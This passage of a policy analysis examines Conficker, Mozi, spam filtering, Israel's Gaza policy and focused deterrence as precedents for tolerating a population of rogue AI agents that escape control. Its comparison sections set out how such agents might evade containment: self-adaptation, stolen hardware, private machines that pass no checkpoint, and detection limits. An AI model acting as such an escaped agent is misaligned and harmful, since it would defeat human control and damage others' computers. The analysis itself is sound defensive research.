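On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw that let attackers take over a Windows computer across a network without its user doing anything. Conficker appeared four weeks later and spread to machines that still had the flaw. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers remained unpatched in January 2009. A second version also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker switched off Windows updates and blocked security companies' websites, so an infected machine was unlikely to repair itself.

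Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown* reported a steady count of around 6 million infected machines later in 2009. Other estimates are higher, and CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* gives up to 15 million.

The infected machines calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's operators could run the same calculation, register one of the names and wait for the machines to connect. Defenders worked out the calculation too, but they had to block all 250 names every day.

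They did this by registering the names first and directing them to their own servers. When an infected machine called for instructions, it reached a server that recorded the call but sent no instructions. This technique, known as sinkholing, cuts a botnet off from its operators and produces a list of the internet addresses of infected machines.

*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that at first a single organisation, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. In February 2009, Microsoft, several security firms, the companies that run domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, formed what became the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of the worm's creators.

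The authors responded within weeks with a new version. From 1 April it generated 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains, many of them run by individual countries. It also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries, and some registries refused to act without a court order. It blocked most of the names anyway, but small errors in March had already let the authors update nearly a million machines. The botnet's only significant use came in April, when those machines downloaded a program that sold fake antivirus software, which almost a million people bought.

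Members of the Conficker Working Group told The Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet, and their biggest failure was leaving millions of machines infected. Some doubted that a complete clean-up had been realistic.

### Six years of sinkhole data

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used the sinkhole's logs to measure how quickly the infections disappeared. The logs covered almost the whole world from February 2009 to September 2014, and the researchers analysed 62 countries. Since the attackers had abandoned the botnet, the decline mostly reflected people cleaning or replacing their machines.

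The logs recorded internet addresses, which can greatly overstate the number of machines, as they did with Torpig. To limit the error, Asghari and colleagues counted the addresses that appeared in an average hour, too short a time for many machines to change address, and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off, but it still gives the right rate of decline if the share it misses stays constant.

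They described each country's infections with two formulas, one for growth towards a ceiling and one for decline by a constant percentage:

before the peak: bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

after the peak: bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint of the growth phase. H is the number of bots at the peak, t_P the date of the peak and γ the weekly rate of decline. The curves fitted the data closely in all 62 countries.

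Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, at 0.01% to more than 1% of broadband subscribers, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. The patch was already two years old by then, and police did not arrest anyone until mid-2011, so neither explains the timing.

In the median country γ was 0.009, so infections fell by 37% a year and halved about every 18 months. The slowest declines were about 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected after six years. At the median rate, it would take about 30 more years for a million infections to fall to one.

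Six of the countries had national centres that collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers and helped customers clean their computers. Infections did not fall detectably faster in those countries. If the centres had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.54). With only six such countries, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, and much of Germany's response to Conficker came before its centre opened in 2010. But the study provides no evidence that a national campaign of notices and advice can eliminate the remaining infections.

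The height of the peak depended much more on how people used their computers. Among users of vulnerable Windows versions, peak infection was about 5.5 times higher in countries with high rates of software piracy than in those with low rates, after allowing for differences in technological development. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software. Asghari and colleagues therefore favoured delivering security updates to every machine by default, including those running unlicensed copies.

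### Counts since 2014

Later counts suggest that the decline slowed. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* gives more than 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared, and *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* (Lemos, 2016) gives about 600,000 in June 2016. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gives the latest global estimate, as many as 500,000 machines. If a million infections had kept falling by 37% a year from September 2014, only about 100,000 would have remained by then. These figures mix addresses with machines and may not be strictly comparable, but a slowdown is plausible because the machines still infected are increasingly those that people are slow to replace.

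No global count exists for 2026, but Conficker is still spreading. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) reports that it remains one of the most common kinds of malware in industrial networks, where control computers may run Windows XP for decades. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (Carhart, 2026) says that companies installing network monitoring for the first time often find 10 to 70 different worms.

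### Why defenders could live with it

Conficker became tolerable mainly because nobody was directing it. Sinkholing blocked the usual route for new instructions, and infected machines accepted only updates signed with a secret key that presumably only its creators held, so other criminals could not easily take them over. The creators also seem to have lost interest in a botnet that the police were watching.

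Conficker stopped changing after its creators abandoned it. They had produced five versions in less than five months, each with new features and some designed to defeat the Working Group's latest measures. After that, defenders faced the same program every year, and any modern antivirus product recognises it. Later versions of Windows lacked the flaw it exploited, so replacing an old computer usually removed a potential host.

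The remaining infections still do some harm. The worm's constant attempts to spread can slow a network, and Lemos describes a law firm whose internet phones failed because of a few infected computers. Carhart and Hoff find that the worm causes more crashes as industrial machines age. The chief executive of their company, Dragos, says Conficker has done more damage to industrial firms than China, Russia and Iran combined, although Dragos sells help with this problem.

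Infected machines are also likely to be vulnerable to other attackers. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs. When they compared the lists day by day, the overlap was 6%, which is still large for two infections that each affected a small share of internet users.

### Why nobody removed it

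Most owners had little reason to act, because their computers seemed to work. Joe Stewart, a member of the Working Group, told Lemos that "we just have to wait for hard drive failure". In many countries the number of infections fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so owners of infected machines were apparently slower than average to upgrade.

No one else had both the duty to clean the machines and the authority to do it. The Working Group offered free removal tools but, as Piscitello notes, could not make anyone use them. It also could not send a removal command through the sinkhole, because the worm would have rejected an update without its creators' signature. Internet providers could identify infected customers, but cleaning cost them money and the disarmed botnet may have seemed a low priority. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers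 ignored repeated warnings and others soon caught the worm again. Finland had consistently low infection rates. Its regulator, national security team and main providers have worked together on infected machines since 2005.

In factories and power plants, removing the worm can be more dangerous than leaving it in place. A control computer may have to run day and night, its supplier may forbid software changes, and a careless scan can stop the process the computer controls. Carhart and Hoff accept leaving an infection in place as one option if managers document and monitor the risk. They also warn that defences tend to weaken when everyone ignores an infection, as antivirus subscriptions lapse and firewall exceptions accumulate.

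### Mozi and WannaCry

Unlike Conficker, Mozi has hardly declined. Mozi is a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that shut down the malware on infected devices. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

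Half the infections lasted less than about 10 hours, but new ones replaced them and the total stayed roughly level. This resembles the endemic state in the simplest epidemic model. The researchers saw no new versions of the program and no new instructions, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. A steady supply of vulnerable devices was apparently enough to sustain it. In September 2025 infections at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, perhaps because customers had connected old, insecure routers.

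Mozi is in some ways a better comparison than Conficker for rogue agents on household devices. It has no central server, and each infected device carries a copy of the malware to pass on. It also shows that a worm can persist without adapting.

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files around the world in May 2017, stops if it can reach a particular domain, which a researcher registered during the outbreak. Carhart and Hoff still find it spreading inside industrial networks that are cut off from the internet, because machines there cannot reach the domain.

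### Why large outbreaks became rarer

Defenders have been better at preventing new outbreaks than at clearing up old ones. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examined a list of 17 major worms released between 1999 and 2017. Thirteen appeared before 2005 and four afterwards. The list's damage estimates are unreliable, but Halstead and Righetti think the decline in major worms is real.

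They attribute it to better security. Most early worms spread by email, and by 2004 Microsoft's filters were catching more than 90% of unwanted messages. That year Microsoft also changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with current patches rose from 5% to 90%. Malware also became harder to write. In a sample of malicious programs, the average effort to write one rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. The two major worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, both appeared within two months of a leak of powerful attack tools from the US National Security Agency.

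The measures that worked were mostly automatic, so they protected people who would have ignored a warning. Automatic patching could also help suppress rogue AI, because it lowers R for every agent that depends on a known flaw.

But capable AI could remove the shortage of skill that has kept large worms rare. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of security experts and forecasters to consider a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write attacks as powerful as the leaked ones. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider that forecast conservative because AI systems have since become much better at writing attacks.

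### Conficker compared with reasoning agents

A population of reasoning agents would lack most of the features that made Conficker tolerable.

| Conficker's reassuring feature | Would rogue AI agents share it? |
|---|---|
| It needed human operators to give it new tasks | No, if the agents can plan for themselves |
| The operators could fear arrest and walk away | No |
| Its methods stopped changing | Probably not |
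| New computers were usually immune | Probably not |
| Infected machines called addresses that defenders could predict | Only if the agents used a predictable meeting place |
| Automatic updates closed the flaw it used | Yes, for known flaws |

The most important difference between Conficker and capable AI agents is that the agents' methods may not stay fixed. Conficker was hardest to contain during the months when its developers were rewriting it, and it became manageable once they stopped. Capable agents could change their own methods, as the Toronto worm did when it exploited newly published flaws, so isolating them from whoever released them would not stop them from adapting.

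Replacing old hardware could also help the agents. A new computer usually has better security, but also more memory and a faster processor, so an agent that got in could run a more capable model. The old machines might still be useful to it, as weak devices were to the Toronto worm.

More owners of infected machines would have a reason to act against a rogue AI than against Conficker, because a large language model uses far more memory and processing power than a small worm. They might notice their machines running slowly or receive larger bills from a cloud provider. Small models on rarely used devices could still escape attention.

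How far the precedent applies therefore depends on how capable the surviving agents are. Agents that could only repeat a few known attacks would behave much like Mozi, and defenders could probably tolerate a few thousand of them. Defenders would need other evidence to justify tolerating agents that can find new ways into patched machines, because Conficker's remnant never had that ability.

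## Spam filtering as permanent management of an automated threat

Spam is a better test than Conficker of whether defenders can tolerate a threat that keeps adapting. Conficker became easy to tolerate after its creators stopped changing it, whereas spammers have kept changing their methods. Even so, most people's email still works.

People once expected to eliminate spam. "Two years from now, spam will be solved," Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told an audience in Davos in January 2004, according to CBS News' *Gates*. Gates proposed making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message, which would barely affect an ordinary person but would slow down anyone sending millions. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* says the forecast also relied on verifying senders' identities and charging tiny fees for email. Spam made up about 60% of email at the time, according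 to Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, which also quotes a Microsoft spokesman's milder forecast that spam would fall to "a very manageable level".

The spokesman was closer to the truth. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* said that whether spam had been solved depended on what "solving" meant. Spam still used enormous amounts of bandwidth and storage, but people with good filters saw much less of it. In the Dahlem terms, Gates had predicted something like eradication, but the industry achieved control.

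### The layers of a spam filter

A mail provider usually checks the sender's reputation first, because that takes the least work. When a computer connects to deliver a message, the provider looks up that computer's internet address on blocklists of known spam sources. Blocklist operators often use spamtraps, which are email addresses that belong to no real person, so anything that arrives there is probably spam.

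Blocklists can work quickly. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, observed 40,864 computers that were sending spam for the Storm botnet. One popular blocklist included 81% of them at some point, and most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions to send spam. Of the computers added later, half were added within an hour and a half.

The second check is authentication. Email's original design lets anyone put any address in the "from" line. A standard called SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, and DMARC lets the owner tell other providers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Since 2024 Google has required all three from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. A spammer can still pass by registering a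 new domain and setting everything up correctly, but the spam is then tied to that domain, which soon gets a bad reputation.

Next, software estimates the probability that the message is spam from its content. Finally, users correct the filter's mistakes by reporting spam in their inboxes and moving real mail out of their junk folders. Providers use these reports to update sender reputations and retrain the content filter. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of their messages that users report as spam below 0.3%.

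### A small Bayesian filter

Early content filters used Bayes' rule, and a small example shows how they work. The filter first counts how often each word appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail. For a new message, it then calculates

odds of spam = prior odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × ...

Each ratio is the share of spam containing the word divided by the share of legitimate mail containing it. Suppose the counts are as follows:

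| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| free | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| appointment | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

If half of all mail is spam, the prior odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. If "pharmacy" is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "free" is 6 times as common, a message with both words has odds of 120 to 1, or a probability of 99.2%. If a real pharmacy writes to confirm an appointment for a free vaccination, a third word, such as "appointment", cuts the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. The calculation assumes that words occur independently of one another, which they don't, so a filter like this tends to be overconfident.

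Whether the pharmacy's message arrives depends on the threshold for blocking. Suppose losing a legitimate message is K times as bad as receiving a spam message. If the probability of spam is p, the expected cost of blocking the message is K × (1 − p) and the expected cost of delivering it is p. Blocking is better when

p > K / (K + 1)

For K = 9 the threshold is 90%, and for K = 99 it is 99%. The next table shows how the choice of threshold might affect an organisation that receives 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones a day. The error counts are invented, and harm is measured in units of one spam message in an inbox.

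| Threshold | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked | Cost if K = 9 | Cost if K = 99 | Cost if K = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 5 | 65 | 515 | 5,015 |
| 99% | 60 | 1 | 69 | 159 | 1,059 |
| 99.9% | 200 | 0.1 | 201 | 210 | 300 |

An organisation that hates losing real mail should therefore accept ten times as much spam as one that doesn't much mind. Mehran Sahami and colleagues published one of the first Bayesian spam filters in 1998, with a threshold of 99.9%. Modern filters use neural networks and far more information than words alone, but someone still has to choose a threshold.

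Spammers responded to content filters by automatically varying each message's wording, and to blocklists by sending through other people's infected computers. Even so, the filters worked well against the Storm botnet. When Kanich and colleagues had it send its pharmacy advertisements to test accounts, about one in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter on a slightly permissive setting let through about one in 760. These figures come from a single campaign, and the researchers warn against using them to rank the services.

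### Why spam pays

A spam campaign makes money only if

M × d × r × v > C

where M is the number of messages sent, d the share delivered, r the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale, v the revenue per sale and C the cost of the campaign. Filters reduce d. They don't have to reduce it to zero, because a campaign stops being worthwhile once its revenue falls below its cost.

Before 2008 nobody had good public data on r. Kanich and colleagues measured it by infiltrating the Storm botnet. They ran eight of the machines that relayed instructions from its controllers to the computers sending spam, and they changed the links in some of the messages. The new links led to the researchers' copy of the advertised shop, which took no payment details. They counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

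| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages the controllers ordered | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Sales | 28 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages ordered. The 28 sales brought in $2,731.88, or just under $8 per million messages. Spammers for hire then charged a little under $80 per million, so a shop that hired them would have lost about 90% of what it paid. If the spammer kept only half of each sale, as was common, delivery would have had to be about 20 times cheaper for the spammer to break even.

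Storm's owners kept sending the advertisements anyway. Kanich and colleagues inferred that the owners were probably selling the drugs themselves and using their own botnet, so the messages cost them very little. The researchers had observed about 1.5% of the botnet, and they scaled up their results to estimate that the whole campaign could bring in around $3.5 million a year, though they stressed how uncertain this was.

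Cheap sending also explains why better filters did not reduce spam. If a filter cuts d by a factor of ten, a spammer with a large enough botnet can restore their revenue by sending ten times as many messages. To remove the profit, defenders may have to attack another part of the formula. In 2011 several members of the same research group bought goods that spammers had advertised and found that three banks handled the payments for about 95% of them. Brand owners and card companies could get the sellers' accounts closed, which was much harder to get around than a blocked message.

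Spam costs other people far more than it earns spammers. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue, even though the revenue is worldwide and the cost is only for the United States. Rao and Reiley add that the cost would be much higher without companies' investment in filtering.

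### The McColo disconnection

In November 2008 defenders tried a more direct approach against McColo, a California hosting company that housed the servers controlling several of the largest spam botnets. McColo accounted for more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). The companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off on 11 November, after seeing evidence of what it was hosting.

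Spam fell at once. Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts, and eWeek's *Google* reports a 70% fall overnight. But the volume began to rise again after two weeks. By the second half of March 2009, about four months after the disconnection, Google's weekly average spam volume was back to its earlier level.

The disconnection had removed the botnets' controllers but left the computers infected, so the spammers needed only to connect them to new servers. When McColo briefly regained a connection through another company, Spamhaus saw the bots start sending spam again within the few hours it lasted. Security researchers quoted in eWeek's *Spam* expected the spammers to choose a design that would be harder to shut down. Conficker's machines also stayed infected, but defenders kept blocking the worm's contact points every day.

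The fall in spam was also smaller for some users than for the internet as a whole. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) describes a study by Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge, who examined mail arriving at a medium-sized internet provider. Spam that blocklists could catch fell by more than total spam, so blocklists stopped a smaller share of what remained. Much of the spam that disappeared would never have reached an inbox. Companies that measured spam after blocklist filtering saw little change, which helps explain why reported falls ranged from 5% to 90%.

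### Spam in the age of AI

Spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). That is well below the 80–90% reported for the years around 2010 in Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013), though some spammers may have moved to other channels. The number of spam messages may not have fallen, because people now send more email. The market research firm Radicati forecast about 376 billion emails a day for 2025. If 45% were spam, that would be about 170 billion spam messages a day, compared with an estimated 120 billion in 2008, though the two figures may not count the same kinds of mail.

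Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which in 2023 it said came to nearly 15 billion messages a day. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 15 million unwanted messages a day would still get through. Outsiders cannot check the claim, and Google cannot count spam that neither its filters nor its users recognise.

Spammers have taken up AI quickly. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails detected by the security company Barracuda. They calibrated three detectors of AI-written text on emails from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. They estimated that language models were writing at least 51% of the spam by April 2025. The figure was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses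 as a manager or supplier to get an employee to send money. Both figures are probably higher now. The criminals seemed to use AI mainly to polish their language and produce many versions of the same message.

There is little sign so far that this has broken the filters. Hao and colleagues studied only emails that Barracuda had caught, so their figures don't measure how many AI-written messages got through. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector trained only on older phishing and ordinary mail. It achieved an F1 score of 91% on 333 AI-written phishing emails. The F1 score combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that are correct. This result is encouraging for a filter that had never seen such messages, but the sample is small and a real provider would need far fewer errors.

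The number of phishing attacks has hardly changed either. *Phishing Activity Trends Report 4th Quarter 2025*, by APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counts 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Asaf Cidon of Columbia University, who worked on the Barracuda study, thinks AI-written spam is not a great worry as long as it remains text, according to *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025).

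AI may do more to raise the response rate, r, than to get messages past filters. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, a language model searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a personalized email. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails. In the formula, tripling r is worth as much to a spammer as tripling the number of messages that get past the filter.

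### How far the precedent applies to rogue agents

Defenders can tolerate spam partly because each message does so little harm. Storm's controllers ordered nearly 350 million advertisements to be sent, which resulted in 28 sales, and a message that gets past the filter normally sits in an inbox until someone deletes it. A rogue agent that defenders miss could go on breaking into computers and adding other agents. Even within email, tolerance depends on the harm per message. Companies don't treat business email compromise as a nuisance, and the FBI received 21,442 complaints of it in 2024, with losses totaling $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint.

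Storm used some of its spam to spread. In two other campaigns, Kanich and colleagues sent people to a harmless imitation of its malware, and 541 of them ran it, about one for every 230,000 messages. They estimated that the whole botnet could gain 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day this way. Spam filters therefore also helped lower the botnet's reproduction number, and would do the same against any rogue agents that spread by tricking people.

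Spam filters can also make frequent mistakes without disaster, because users see and correct many of them. Their reports give a large provider an enormous number of labelled examples. An agent running quietly on somebody's computer would produce few reports, so defenders would learn much more slowly what they had missed.

Rogue agents would probably also be far rarer than spam, so false alarms would be a bigger problem, as they are for random inspections. At the 99% threshold in the example above, the spam filter makes 940 correct blocks for each wrong one. If one computer in a million were running a rogue agent, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every agent it found. So defenders could not automatically shut down every suspicious machine the way email providers block suspicious mail.

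Defenders also control the inbox. Every message has to pass through the recipient's mail provider, which can refuse it without anyone else's permission. A few large providers can change the rules for almost everyone, as Google did for bulk senders. Cloud companies have similar power over agents on their own servers. But an agent on a private computer can keep running without passing any such checkpoint, and the computer's owner may not know it is there.

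The economic defence would work against some agents. One that rents a server for $2 an hour needs $48 a day to keep running. If it earned the money by fraud, banks could freeze its accounts and cloud companies could demand proof of identity, and it would lose the server when it could no longer pay. But an agent on a stolen machine pays no rent, just as the Storm botnet's owners had almost no sending costs. It also may not need a profit, whereas most spammers will give up if they keep losing money.

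The spam precedent therefore most strongly supports tolerating a population of weak agents that depend on rented servers and do little damage individually. It gives much less support for tolerating capable agents that run on stolen hardware.

Even where the precedent applies, people can easily underestimate the resources suppression requires and the mistakes it makes. Someone who sees a few spam messages a week has no reason to think about the servers, staff and software that reject the rest, or about real messages lost in junk folders. Better blocking can also make the threat harder to measure. APWG recorded 81,710 spam campaigns in the third quarter of 2025 and 45,355 in the fourth, but it notes that email systems are now stopping users from forwarding phishing messages to the organisations that count them.

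## Tolerated threats in counterterrorism and organized crime policing

Governments have long faced opponents who plan attacks, hide their preparations and react to what the authorities do. In counterterrorism and policing, officials have often tried to limit such threats rather than eliminate them. The results range from a steep fall in youth homicides in Boston to the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel.

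### Terrorism as a nuisance

In October 2004 John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for US president, told the New York Times Magazine that the country should return to a time when "terrorists are not the focus of our lives, but they're a nuisance". Kerry, a former prosecutor, compared terrorism with prostitution and illegal gambling, which the police never expect to end. He said the aim was to reduce organized crime until it was no longer rising or threatening people's lives every day, as quoted in Salon's *The terrorist “nuisance”* (2004).

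President George W. Bush told a rally that the goal was to defeat terrorism, not to reduce it to "some acceptable level of nuisance", according to The New York Sun's *Bush Puts Down Kerry as ‘Naive’ For Terming Terror a ‘Nuisance’*. His campaign also asked in a television advertisement how Kerry could protect people without understanding the threat. The Los Angeles Times column *The Political Alchemists* replied that hoping to make terrorism a nuisance is different from thinking it already is one.

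Even some of Kerry's critics accepted the goal. The New York Sun column *Why John Kerry Scares Me* agreed that nobody can eliminate terrorism and noted that Bush had made a similar point that August, but it objected to Kerry's methods.

A low and steady number of attacks does not show that the threat is small, because a group can carry out few attacks for years while it prepares for a large one. Neither side said much about this weakness in Kerry's test.

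### Mowing the grass

Israel's policy towards Hamas, the Islamist group that seized control of Gaza in 2007, had this weakness. In *Mowing the Grass in Gaza* (2014), the Israeli strategy scholars Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir set out the reasoning behind the policy. They argued that Hamas was implacable and well entrenched, so Israel could expect neither peace with it nor a quick victory. They concluded that Israel simply had to "mow the grass" from time to time.

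Israel tolerated a certain amount of rocket fire, then launched short, forceful operations to destroy weapons and kill commanders. Each operation was supposed to leave Hamas weaker and less willing to attack, which would bring a period of quiet. Inbar and Shamir expected Hamas to recover and Israel to repeat the process for a long time. Israel fought major rounds of fighting with Hamas in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021.

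### The 7 October attack

After 11 days of fighting in May 2021, Israeli officers believed that Hamas had lost heavily and would avoid another major war. On 7 October 2023, about 5,500 attackers entered Israel through 114 breaches in the border fence, according to military findings reported in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

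The Israeli military published a summary of its own investigation in February 2025. According to the summary, officers had seen Hamas as a "limited and reactive threat" and had assumed they would get early warning of any large offensive (CBS News, *Israel's army underestimated Hamas' capabilities before Oct. 7 attack*). They thought Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel. The military concluded that Hamas had deliberately encouraged this belief (Michigan Public, *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack*, 2025).

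Meanwhile, Hamas was growing. A 2016 Israeli memo estimated its forces at 27,000, up by 6,000 in two years, and said Hamas wanted 40,000 by 2020, according to Israel National News, which was relaying a New York Times report. Military planners thought Hamas could invade at up to eight points on the border in the worst case, but it had more than 60 attack routes (Goldenberg, 2025, *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7*).

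In findings published in March 2025, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, blamed a policy of buying calm for allowing a "massive buildup", according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). Qatar had sent millions of dollars to Gaza's Hamas-run government with Israel's approval, and the Shin Bet said Hamas diverted the money to its military. Qatar called the accusations false.

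Israel's Shin Bet had obtained versions of the Hamas battle plan in 2018 and 2022. Officers dismissed the second, known as Jericho Wall, as unrealistic. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, a military planning document from November 2022 devoted one of its roughly 60 pages to a possible large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid". The head of the armed forces first heard of the plan two weeks into the war.

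Shortly before Hamas attacked, 45 Israeli SIM cards came into use inside Gaza. Shin Bet officers discounted them because a similar number had come into use a year earlier and no attack had followed. But the military later concluded that Hamas had come close to launching its offensive three times before. If the earlier SIM cards were linked to one of those times, the officers had mistaken a postponed attack for a false alarm.

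Both agencies were investigating themselves. Their admission that they misread Hamas is fairly convincing because it embarrasses them, but their claims about other people's mistakes need more caution. The military's investigation did not judge political decisions, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu long opposed an independent state commission. On 25 November 2026, a newly elected parliament gave preliminary approval to a bill to create one, by 65 votes to 50, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). The bill must pass three more readings.

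### Whether the doctrine failed

Defenders of mowing the grass can reply that Israel had stopped doing it. In the escalations between 2021 and 2023, its policy was to strike Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, and spare Hamas operatives. Three months before the attack, Netanyahu ordered the military to reduce tension in Gaza and concentrate on other fronts, according to Ynet. Inbar and Shamir had called for continued willingness to use force, so on this view the lesson is to strike more often.

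They can also point to the harm done by the alternative, since a bad policy can still be better than the others available. Israel responded to the attack with a war intended to destroy Hamas, and by February 2025 the war had killed more than 48,000 Palestinians.

But the first reply does not explain how Israel would have known when to strike. Rocket fire usually set off the large operations, so Hamas could avoid one by holding its fire while it prepared. Evidence also suggests that Hamas learned how to fight from repeated operations. According to War on the Rocks, Hamas turned to tunnels when surface defences improved, relied more on rockets after Israel attacked the tunnels, and then spent years planning how to get past Israel's missile defences and new border wall. Lieberman (2025), in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, argues that repeated punishment combined with strong defences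 can create an "attrition trap" that favours the weaker side.

Israel's military concluded that the country should not have tried to manage a conflict with an enemy that wanted to destroy it, and should not let such a threat develop on its border. Hamas also had political grievances, and negotiating with human opponents is sometimes an alternative to destroying or containing them. The case is most useful here as a warning against treating a lack of attacks as evidence of weakness.

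### Focused deterrence in Boston

Police have had better results when they promised to punish one kind of behaviour and kept the promise. In the mid-1990s, researchers working with the Boston police found that 61 gangs were responsible for at least 60% of the city's youth homicides, although their members, about 1,300 in total, made up less than 1% of its young people.

Operation Ceasefire, which began in 1996, aimed to stop gang shootings rather than break up the gangs. Police, prosecutors and probation officers called members to meetings and told them that if anyone in a gang shot someone, the authorities would use every legal means against the whole gang. They would enforce old warrants, tighten probation, target its drug sales and seek federal charges. Community workers at the same meetings offered help with jobs and schooling. Police went on making ordinary drug arrests, but they saved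 crackdowns on whole gangs for violence. They publicised the case of a gang member with a long record who had received almost 20 years in prison after being caught with a single bullet.

This approach, called focused deterrence, depends on a gang being better off if it holds back. As a simplification, a gang will avoid a shooting if

(p₁ − p₀) × L > G

where p₁ is the chance of a crackdown after a shooting, p₀ the chance if the gang holds back, L the loss from a crackdown and G the gain from the shooting. Suppose L is 100 and G is 10. If p₁ is 30% and p₀ is 5%, a shooting adds 25 to the gang's expected losses, so it isn't worthwhile. If the police crack down constantly and p₀ rises to 25%, a shooting adds only 5, and the threat no longer works. The police therefore have to be lenient towards gangs that hold back as well as severe towards those that don't.

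Homicides of people aged 24 and under in Boston fell from an average of 44 a year in 1991–95 to 26 in 1996 and 15 in 1997. A 2001 evaluation by Anthony Braga, David Kennedy and colleagues associated the programme with a 63% fall in the monthly number. But violence was also falling in many other American cities, and in 2005 Richard Rosenfeld and colleagues could not clearly distinguish Boston's decline from that of other large cities, partly because the yearly numbers were small.

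Later programmes provide better evidence. *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2018) combined 24 evaluations and found a moderate average reduction in crime, about 0.38 standard deviations. None of the 24 was a randomised trial. Cities tend to start such programmes when violence is unusually high, and it would often fall from such a peak without them. A good comparison group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and the stricter evaluations found smaller effects.

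Researchers have since run randomized trials. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) covers 50 evaluations, nine of them randomized. Crime was 23% lower with the programme across all 50, and 16% lower in the randomized trials. Programmes against gang violence had the largest effects. The approach probably reduces crime, though by less than the early figures from Boston suggested. Many cities have trouble running it as designed or keeping it going, according to the review.

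### The removal of cartel leaders

In late 2006 the Mexican government began a campaign against drug cartels that focused on arresting or killing their leaders. Mexico recorded about 8,900 homicides in 2007 and about 27,200 in 2011.

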